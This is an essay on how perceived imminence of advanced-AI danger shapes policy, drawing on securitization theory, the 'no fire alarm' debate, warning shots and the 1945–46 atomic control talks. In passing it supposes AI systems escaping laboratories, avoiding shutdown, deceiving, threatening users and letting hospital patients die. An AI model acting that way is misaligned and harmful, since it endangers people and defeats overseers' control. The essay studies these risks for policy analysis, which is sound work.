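# Perceived imminence of danger from advanced AI, and acting before harm is visible

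## How threats come to justify emergency measures, and where timing enters

Perceived imminence is how soon decision-makers or the public believe a danger will arrive. It strongly influences what governments are willing to do. If people believe an invasion or an epidemic is weeks away, their government may close borders, seize supplies or rule by decree, and most of them will tolerate it. The same government funds research and holds consultations when people think the danger is decades away.

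The worst harms that researchers expect from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do not fit this pattern well. They are forecasts, experts disagree about how severe they would be and when they would happen, and by the time anyone could observe them it may be too late to prevent them. The most serious is loss of control, in which AI systems far more capable than people act against human interests and nobody can stop them.

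States also have reason to care about advanced AI because a rival might get it first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China carries three dangers: one country may overtake the other, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of its future. Strategists know the first two from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new, and it threatens the winner as much as the loser. A government that comes to believe very powerful AI is close therefore has reason to speed up, for fear of its rival, but also to slow down, preferably together with the rival, for fear of losing control.

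### Securitization

In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The approach is called the Copenhagen School because they worked together at a peace research institute in Copenhagen.

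Securitization theory is rooted in the philosophy of language. Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory* that Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that changes a situation instead of describing it. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Wæver argued that a leader who calls something a security threat is likewise claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

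The 1998 theory breaks this act into parts. A securitizing actor, such as a president, ministry or pressure group, tells an audience that an issue threatens the survival of a referent object (the thing to be protected) and requires extraordinary measures. In an epidemic, for example, a prime minister (the actor) tells parliament and the public (the audience) that a virus threatens the population (the referent object), and asks for the power to keep people in their homes (the measure). This is a securitizing move, which succeeds when the audience accepts both the account of the threat and the measure. Baele and Thomson stress that acceptance is never automatic. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, recalls two conditions from the 1998 book that help a move succeed. The speaker has to follow the accepted form of a security claim and hold a position from which to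 make it. A defence minister holds such a position, but a scientist with better evidence may not.

A threat does not have to be real to be securitized. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a successful securitization shows that the portrayal persuaded people. An audience can also dismiss a danger that later kills many of its members. The theory's founders were wary of securitization because emergency powers narrow the room for argument and let leaders get around democratic procedure. They generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary political bargaining. The same concern applies to AI, since if a government accepts a mistaken forecast as an emergency, people lose liberties, money or the benefits of the technology.

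Scholars still disagree about how much the audience matters. Thierry Balzacq and others in the "sociological" camp hold that a move's success depends on its circumstances: the mood of the listeners, the power each side brings, and the events of the day. Vuori defends Wæver's emphasis on the act itself, which can alter the rights and duties around an issue, and wants scholars to study that effect separately from the feelings the act stirs up. Both views are useful for understanding forecasts of danger. The audience determines whether a warning persuades, but even a failed warning becomes part of the setting for the next one, and may leave later listeners more receptive or tired of hearing it.

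### Urgency as part of the claim

Definitions of securitization nearly always refer to time. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, securitization typically depends on a perceived threat to existence, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to bypass established norms. Under one of Buzan and Wæver's later definitions, quoted in Stritzel (2007), a successful speaker must "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". The speaker usually stresses urgency, warns of a point of no return and offers a way out, according to E-International Relations' student introduction, *Securitisation Theory*.

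The case for emergency measures logically depends on urgency, because such measures skip debate, consultation, legislation and appeal. Those steps are slow, but people value them. If there is time for them, a grave danger is a reason to pass a good law through the normal process, not to bypass it. A speaker who wants exceptional measures must therefore claim that ordinary politics will finish too late. Without that claim, the rest of the argument may still be true and alarming, but it no longer supports the measure.

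A distant danger is hard to present as an emergency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish threats from risks. A threat has a direct causal path to harm and is "looming", which gives security its urgency. A risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible, and it can be uncertain and far off. In the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt from earlier work, talk of threats justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, while talk of risks justifies precautions such as safety margins.

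American officials have described AI both as a risk to be managed and as a threat. When Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "risk" made up 42 percent of the labels they attached to its passages and "regulation" another 20 percent. Other government texts named adversaries and called for urgent action. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should prefer managing risk to identifying threats, because it supports cooperation and lasts longer. That may well be right for most of what AI does, but it assumes there is time to build regulation at the ordinary pace. Someone who expects loss of control within three years will not find the advice much help.

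### When humanity is the thing to be protected

In securitization, the referent object (what must be protected) is usually a state or a nation. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or, in the case of AI, humanity as a whole. Macrosecuritization can group many smaller security claims under one large danger.

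They also restated why the Copenhagen School had expected the level of states to dominate. States easily cast each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for a claim made on behalf of the entire world. Humanity has no parliament, army or spokesperson whom everyone accepts, so anyone who wants to protect it has to persuade several governments separately. Each of those governments has been told for years that the danger is one of the others.

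Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed a theory of macrosecuritization failure to address this problem. The tribute *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) describes the puzzle he started from. The great powers came to agree that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter were existential threats that called for extraordinary action. They did not reach such agreement on climate change, biodiversity loss, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI, or the international control of atomic energy, which they discussed and abandoned in the 1940s. All of these issues could be described as involving dangers to everyone, so the size of the danger cannot explain the difference.

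Sears's answer was that two stories compete for the attention of the great powers. In one, humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is in danger from a rival and must be strong. If the story about humanity prevails, the great powers may reach a consensus. If the national story prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger and macrosecuritization fails. Three variables influence which story wins:

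- the stability of the distribution of power among states;
- the power and interests of the domestic actors who try to persuade each government;
- the beliefs and perceptions of political leaders about threats.

When the ranking of the great powers is settled, a shared limit leaves each of them roughly where it was. When the ranking is shifting, a rising state thinks the limit will hold it back, and a declining state fears that the rising one will cheat. AI makes this worse because it is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues contrast it with planes and missiles, and expect governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Domestic actors matter because governments usually learn about a danger from scientists, generals, companies and officials, who have their own stakes in what the danger turns out to be.

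Timing matters mainly through leaders' beliefs about it. A leader has some idea of how bad a danger is, how likely it is, and whether it will arrive during their own term or someone else's. A forecast, an accident or a sudden advance can change that idea quickly, while the distribution of power and domestic interests tend to change slowly. This makes beliefs about timing an attractive target for anyone who wants action. But a shorter timeline can encourage either caution or racing, because a leader who learns that superintelligence may be two years away learns both that loss of control may be that close and that a rival may have the technology by then.

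A study of 25 statements and documents from government, technical organizations and the press, by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, gives some sense of how separate the two stories are in American talk about AI. They coded the texts and counted how often pairs of labels appeared together. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" never appeared with "militarization", but appeared with "regulation" 19 times and with "control" 41 times. Technical and scientific organizations leaned toward the story about humanity. People who spoke of catastrophe seem to have been asking for different things from those who spoke of adversaries. However, the sample is small, its only press sources are CNN and *The New York Times*, and the counts cannot show whom the texts persuaded.

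Sears's theory has critics. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, since the Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This objection is serious because great powers can declare a common danger and sign a treaty without reducing the danger. Hobson and Corry worry that the appeal to humanity could work too well, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states could pass off their own interests as everyone's. Beijing could suspect this of a limit on AI that Washington proposed in humanity's name, and Washington could suspect the same of a Chinese proposal.

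Another explanation, from *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), centres on time rather than great-power rivalry. Using the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change, the paper argues that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption of an indefinite future. Saying that humanity may come to an end challenges that assumption, so policymakers "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something the world can live with forever. If this is right, easing great-power rivalry would not be enough, because even friendly governments would tend to treat the danger as a permanent background condition. The two explanations are compatible, and they would be hard to tell apart in a case where rivalry was intense and the danger also seemed remote.

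### Three meanings of "imminent"

Public opinion about nuclear war shows that people can take a danger seriously without treating it as pressing. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and examines why nuclear weapons still exist. Its author's forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes surveys in which many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues found two reasons in 1986. Respondents saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now, and they felt they could do nothing about it. Politicians with a few years in office also have reason to put off dealing with a danger that seems distant, and so do their successors.

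"Imminent" can mean at least three things: that the harm is near in time, that it is nearly certain, or that the last chance to prevent it is near. A doctor who speaks of imminent organ failure, for example, mostly means that it is nearly certain. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which is often harmless because all three apply to a burning house or an advancing army.

With AI, the last chance to prevent a harm can come before the harm is near or nearly certain. Suppose the best forecast is that the first AI system able to escape human control is ten years away, and that there is a one-in-four chance such a system would escape. Suppose also that the only reliable protection is international inspection of the data centres where companies train these systems, and that it would take four years to negotiate the treaty and six more to build and install the equipment. Preparation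 would then take all ten years, so it would have to begin this year, even though the harm is a decade away and will probably not happen.

As the example shows, two ministers can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the matter is urgent, because one thinks inspection would take ten years to set up and the other thinks it would take three. The time needed to agree on protective measures and put them into effect is usually called response time. Warning time is the interval between the first widely convincing sign of danger and irreversible harm. A government that waits for the sign is betting that warning time will be longer than response time. If inspection takes ten years to set up, a sign that came two years before the harm would come eight years too late. Some argue that advanced AI will have no "fire alarm", meaning a signal after which everyone knows that everyone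 else knows it is acceptable to act. If they are right, the sign might never come.

To learn from an episode in which a danger came to seem near, one needs to know what made it seem near, and to whom. A forecast that alarms researchers may never reach a president, and an accident that frightens the public may not worry the military. It also matters what people then did, as distinct from what they said or signed, and what happened when the measures they took conflicted with the state's security interests. This last point is the hardest to establish, because many measures never meet such a conflict. A government that keeps a dangerous AI model out of foreign hands may be protecting humanity, its own lead over a rival, or both, and the decision looks the same from outside. Observers can tell the two motives apart only when protecting humanity would require the state to give up some of its advantage.

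## The argument that advanced AI will have no fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Yudkowsky argued that no future event would make it clear to everyone when to start preparing for AGI. He was answering people who thought AGI was too far away to prepare for and assumed that such an event would come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his view that people can either act despite the uncertainty or wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

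### The smoke-filled room

The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, and smoke soon began to enter the room. Some students sat alone, and others sat in groups of three, none of whom knew what the experiment was about. In another version, one student sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke.

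Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with the two passive actors. No one in five of the eight groups of three reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each member of a group had independently had a lone student's 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, all three would have stayed quiet in only about one group in 64.

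Eight groups is a small sample, but later research found the same general pattern. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies from the 1960s to 2010, many of which showed that people are less likely to help when others are present. The review also found exceptions in some dangerous emergencies. Groups may therefore do better when the danger is obvious, but that would not help much when the signs of danger are debatable.

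Yudkowsky explains the students' behaviour by pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately feel uneasy but take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, notes in *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky, that Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation. They thought that people who saw relaxed companions really did conclude that the smoke was harmless. Students who had stayed in the room said they took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them denied that the others in the room had influenced them.

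A fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms go off when nothing is burning. Smoke coming from under a door is a better reason to leave. But in Yudkowsky's account, the alarm adds common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so people can walk out without worrying about looking foolish.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AI

Yudkowsky argued that experts often cannot tell when a technology is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

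Yudkowsky picked these examples because the experts were wrong, and he grants that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He argues that experts make both kinds of forecast when they do not see how to achieve a breakthrough, which feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

Most people are in a worse position than Fermi was to predict a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, and everyone else has to guess from average knowledge. Specialists also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how quickly machine-learning tools were improving, the most common answer was that one graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

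He also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI rested on any real model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers: putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring high on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

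A survey of 352 machine-learning researchers gave him another reason for doubt. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. When a nearly identical question referred to every *task* instead, the figure was only 44 years. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap, because respondents asked about occupations had to give dates for several individual jobs first, and this may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, a government would have trouble planning around forecasts that differ by 77 years on such similar questions.

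Yudkowsky thought that a striking achievement would not settle the matter, because people could always read it either as progress in AI or as a sign that the task was easier than they had thought. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result showed some progress in AI, but it mostly showed that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. He took the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo at the board game Go more seriously, because its methods were more general, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought. Such replies will often be partly true, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated the most.

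According to Yudkowsky, leading scientists had said they would come to believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them in conversation. He expected none of this to happen until AGI had more or less arrived.

He suggested a way for readers to check whether uncertainty is what holds them back. A reader who believes there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years, and who feels unsure about supporting a policy, can imagine that everyone else believes the same and thinks the policy is right. If supporting it then feels easy, the reader was worried about standing alone, not unsure about the date. The same is true of a minister who would accept limits on AI as soon as three allied governments did, without any new evidence.

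### Grace's reply: people act without alarms

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he is wrong about alarms, including fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also sounding. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, then responded quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

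She suspects that people in places such as schools and dormitories leave in large part because an authority requires it. Someone decided long ago that everybody must leave when the bell rings, so leaving does not show that you are afraid.

Grace also gives cases in which people became cautious without any single alarm. In the 1970s a few biologists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concern spread until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards, although other scientists opposed them until the end. She sees something similar when people smell smoke at home. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs the air, and a third goes to look, with each response making the next less awkward.

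Evidence that people can cite also helps, because they do not have to rely on their own judgement. Grace gives the example of a survey she helped run, in which the median machine-learning expert gave about a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Embarrassment about fear cannot explain all of the hesitation. In an earlier experiment, Darley and Latané let participants overhear someone having what sounded like a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only witness reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see their reactions. People also find it hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class or to be the first to dance, and neither involves danger. Grace concludes that the problem is mostly a reluctance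 to act differently from the group. If she is right, a few states acting together could do a lot to get others to act, even without new evidence about AI.

Grace's reply weakens Yudkowsky's claim that people will keep failing to act until the end, but it does not show that they will act fast enough. The biologists at Asilomar could pause their own experiments, whereas limits on AI would need the agreement of rival governments and of companies with a lot of money at stake. Grace herself writes in a footnote that the coordinated moment to act on AI will come later than she would choose, "and I suspect too late".

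People also build alarms, as she points out, and someone could build one for AI. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a method for choosing early-warning milestones with the help of experts and diagrams of how one advance leads to another. Companies or governments could then agree in advance what they would do when AI reached one of these milestones.

### Would a warning shot do instead?

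Many people who work on AI safety hope for warning shots, limited incidents that show a larger danger is real while there is still time to respond. For example, an AI system might copy itself out of a company's computers and cause some damage before engineers stop it. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is one candidate for a warning shot.

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that things would go from apparently fine to catastrophic with little in between. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption now looks weaker because AI abilities are uneven and progress may be more gradual than those writers expected. For example, a system that is good at deception but bad at covering its tracks would probably get caught.

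The launch of Sputnik offers some support for the idea that shocks can prompt action that forecasts cannot. The Soviet Union launched the satellite, the world's first, in 1957, and by 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues from this case that a shock makes people see the meaning of facts they already had, since Americans knew about Soviet science before Sputnik but had stayed complacent. But Sputnik also led the United States to compete harder, and an AI incident could do the same, especially if it showed that a rival's systems were ahead.

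People can also explain an incident away. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and Microsoft patched the behaviour. A warning shot by definition does little harm, so sceptics can cite the lack of harm as proof that there was no danger. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of such near misses, each of which made the staff a little more relaxed.

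Even deaths caused by AI might not convince people of the danger. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Elmore proposes teaching people about the danger beforehand so that they recognize an incident when it happens.

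One commenter on Elmore's essay sees a different use for small accidents, which is that engineers can learn from them. Investigators study plane crashes in detail, and engineers make the next aircraft safer, without needing to persuade anyone that crashes are bad. Much of AI safety may well improve in this way. But the method only works if people survive each accident and have time to learn from it, and those who fear loss of control doubt that either would be true.

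The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists what an incident would need to produce effective limits on AI. The incident has to come early enough, happen suddenly, and shock and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development rather than more. A workable policy should be ready by then, with people in a position to argue for it.

The post applies this list to several kinds of disaster. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would shock people, but they might never be able to prove that AI was involved, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. If AI-controlled drones won a battle, generals would order more of them. The post concludes that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.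 It was written by people who want an immediate halt to AI development and so have reason to discourage waiting, but readers can accept that each of these incidents would create demand for more AI without sharing that view.

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a real test of whether governments act on a warning. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats the pandemic as a warning about worse biological dangers and argues that governments responded inadequately. The 2026 post puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and notes how little governments have since done about protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air. Pandemics are a familiar danger that no large industry profits from denying, so it is hard to see why governments would do better with a less familiar danger from a profitable technology.

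A warning may also change people's minds too little to alarm them. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for evidence that would change their minds. The strongest candidate was a finding by an evaluation group that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Few of them would be likely to call that an emergency, although regulators would never license an aircraft with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

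### What happened when AI passed the milestones

Yudkowsky made his prediction nine years ago, and AI has passed many milestones since then. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including playing Go, passing a Turing test (holding a written conversation that people cannot tell from a human's), creating art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, but none led to wide agreement that AGI was imminent. Some people thought the release of ChatGPT in 2022 came close to a fire alarm, because it made the public aware of AI and more people began to work on AI safety.

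In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made one of the clearest proposals for warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. His "canaries" included self-driving cars and AI doctors, and he expected ample time to prepare after they appeared. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader objected that if there was not ample time between the canaries and AGI, people should worry much sooner. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and most people treat them as a transport service rather than as a warning.

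The mathematical results of 2026 were harder to dismiss. AFP (July 2026), in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in November. Understanding AI (November 2026), in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", described how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A computer had checked every step, so nobody could reasonably call the proof wrong or the achievement small.

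People could still disagree about what it meant. An AI can practise mathematics and find out at once whether it is right, because computers can check proofs. A sceptic could argue that running a company or a war allows no such immediate check.

Yudkowsky's prediction has held for the older milestones, and the mathematical results can be read in the same two ways he described for chess and Go. Even if people agreed on when AGI would arrive, they could still disagree about whether it would be dangerous, and mathematics contest scores cannot resolve that disagreement.

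The response to ChatGPT fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Concern grew and more people took up safety work, although nobody had sounded an alarm that everyone accepted.

### How long can a government wait?

A government that waits for visible harm will be safe only if the warning time, *W*, is longer than the response time, *R*. The warning time starts when a sign convinces nearly everyone.

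Suppose that people would permanently lose control of AI in 2040. In 2034 an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, and engineers shut it down. Experts are evenly split over whether this was a warning shot or a bug, and they keep arguing until a worse incident in 2036 convinces nearly everyone of the danger. That is four years before the loss of control, so *W* is four years. Governments need one year to agree on a limit, two to work out how to check that everyone obeys it, and two more to install the equipment, so *R* is five years. The protection is ready in 2041, a year after people lose control.

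Without the two years of argument over the first incident, *W* would have been six years and the protection would have been ready in time, in 2039. Governments could also have shortened *R* to three years by having their engineers work out the checks before anything went wrong. The second incident would then have come early enough. Such preparation is a small burden compared with limiting AI, and it makes sense even for someone who thinks the danger is unlikely.

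A real government does not know *W*, and it may respond to a danger that does not exist. A false alarm can do serious harm. Limits on AI could delay medical treatments and give officials powers they are slow to give up. A false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned about fire.

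An invented example shows how these costs compare with the risk of waiting. Suppose that the catastrophe would cause a loss, *L*, of 1,000 units, and that protection has a cost, *C*, of 20 units and always works if it is ready in time. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that, if it is real, a convincing warning comes early enough to respond. A government that acts now pays *C* whatever happens. If it waits, it loses nothing if the danger is not real, *C* if the danger is real and the warning comes in time, and *L* if the danger is real and the warning does not come in time. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *L*].

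| Invented case | *p* | *q* | *C* | Expected loss, acting now | Expected loss, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 51 |
| Timely warning more likely | 10% | 90% | 20 | 20 | 11.8 |
| Danger less likely | 2% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Protection more expensive | 10% | 50% | 80 | 80 | 54 |

In the starting case it is better to act now, even though the money has a 90 percent chance of being wasted. Waiting is better if a timely warning is very likely, which is why it matters whether people can rely on warning shots. Waiting is also better if the danger is improbable enough. Another commenter on Elmore's essay put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million and opposed a global pause, which is a reasonable conclusion from that estimate.

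The last row of the table matters most for rival powers. If the United States and China limited AI together, each would give up some of AI's benefits but roughly keep its place relative to the other. A country that acted alone would also risk falling behind, so it might lose 80 instead of 20. Both governments could then put the danger at 10 percent and still decide to wait, even though both would be better off if they acted together.

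## Atomic weapons, 1945–1946, and control proposed after visible harm

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed well over 100,000 people. After that, the belief that one bomb could destroy a city no longer depended on forecasts. Ten months later the American government made a conditional offer to hand its atomic programme to an international authority, and the Soviet Union responded with a proposal to ban the bomb. The talks had failed by the end of 1946.

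Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no government in the 1940s proposed anything comparable to the American offer for any other weapon. They attribute support for the offer partly to fear of the bomb and partly to a feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. Visible harm led governments to discuss ideas that would once have seemed naive, but it did not produce a treaty.

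### A warning from Chicago

In June 1945, before the atomic bomb had been used, seven of the scientists working on it at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the weapon. It said other nations might then overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.

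Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then offer to give it up if other countries would accept supervision. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance of agreement, because few countries would trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it. They expected visible harm to make cooperation harder because one of the parties to the agreement would have caused it, whereas people who hope for AI warning shots expect such harm to make cooperation easier.

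The proposed agreement would have required every country to let international agents monitor part of its economy. In the simpler version, agents at the mines would have rationed uranium so that no country had enough for bombs, which would also have ruled out nuclear power. The other version, which required more trust, would have let countries produce as much as they liked while agents tracked every pound of uranium.

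The report also argues that if agreement was unlikely, the United States should put off revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead. The same forecast of three or four years could therefore support seeking an early agreement or keeping the bomb secret for longer, depending on whether the reader thought the Soviet Union would cooperate.

### What each side would have had to give up, and when

Only the United States had bombs. Under any agreement, the Americans would have to give up weapons and know-how, and the Soviets would have to give up their secrecy and their attempt to catch up. Carrying it out would take years, and whichever side went first would be exposed if the other stopped halfway.

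In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, suggested introducing international control of atomic weapons in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors and exchange more practical knowledge, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The version that Secretary of State James Byrnes took to Moscow in December allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete.

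In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority produced a more detailed plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of it, and Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the text. Oppenheimer's group did not trust a simple ban, or one backed only by inspectors, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in a substance that was supposed to make it useless for bombs, though denaturing turned out not to work.

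The plan was designed to give warning of violations. Only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so anyone else who did it would be breaking the rules, and a country that seized one of the authority's plants would reveal its intentions to everyone. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that the others could respond to a seizure.

The United States would give the negotiators some theoretical information at the start, then transfer its other secrets, its plants and its bombs over a period of years. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory early, because the authority's first job was to control raw materials. Oppenheimer's group reassured American readers that atomic plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, which would leave the country "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down, an advantage that Soviet readers could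 also see.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and Baruch made the terms stricter. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council veto to block such punishment.

His argument depended on how quickly a country could make a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. "To delay may be to die." This is the claim of urgency that securitization theorists describe.

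Baruch did not see American disarmament as urgent. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviets would have to reveal their uranium resources first, and the Americans could then abandon the process after giving up very little.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. His draft treaty banned the making and use of atomic weapons and gave countries three months from its entry into force to destroy any they had. Only the United States had any at that point. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all spoken in favour of the American approach.

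| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Some theoretical knowledge at once; its other secrets, plants and bombs over a period of years | Control of its uranium early on; any bomb programme of its own |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Bomb-making, existing bombs and remaining know-how, once control was working | Secrecy about its uranium at the start; its bomb programme; its veto over punishment |
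| Gromyko, June 1946 | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect | The right to build a bomb, which it did not yet have |

Each government had military reasons for wanting the other to make the first concession. American troops were leaving Europe while the Soviet army stayed. The United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly.

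In a June 1946 telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), the American ambassador in Moscow called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the real issue, which he thought was inspection. The Soviet position moved a little that November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to cables from his files described in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By then he had been running a crash programme to build a bomb for over a year. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

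The veto took up much of the argument but may have mattered least. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had almost no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was the threat of war, which no voting rule could prevent or guarantee. They also conclude that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nothing came of the endorsement because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

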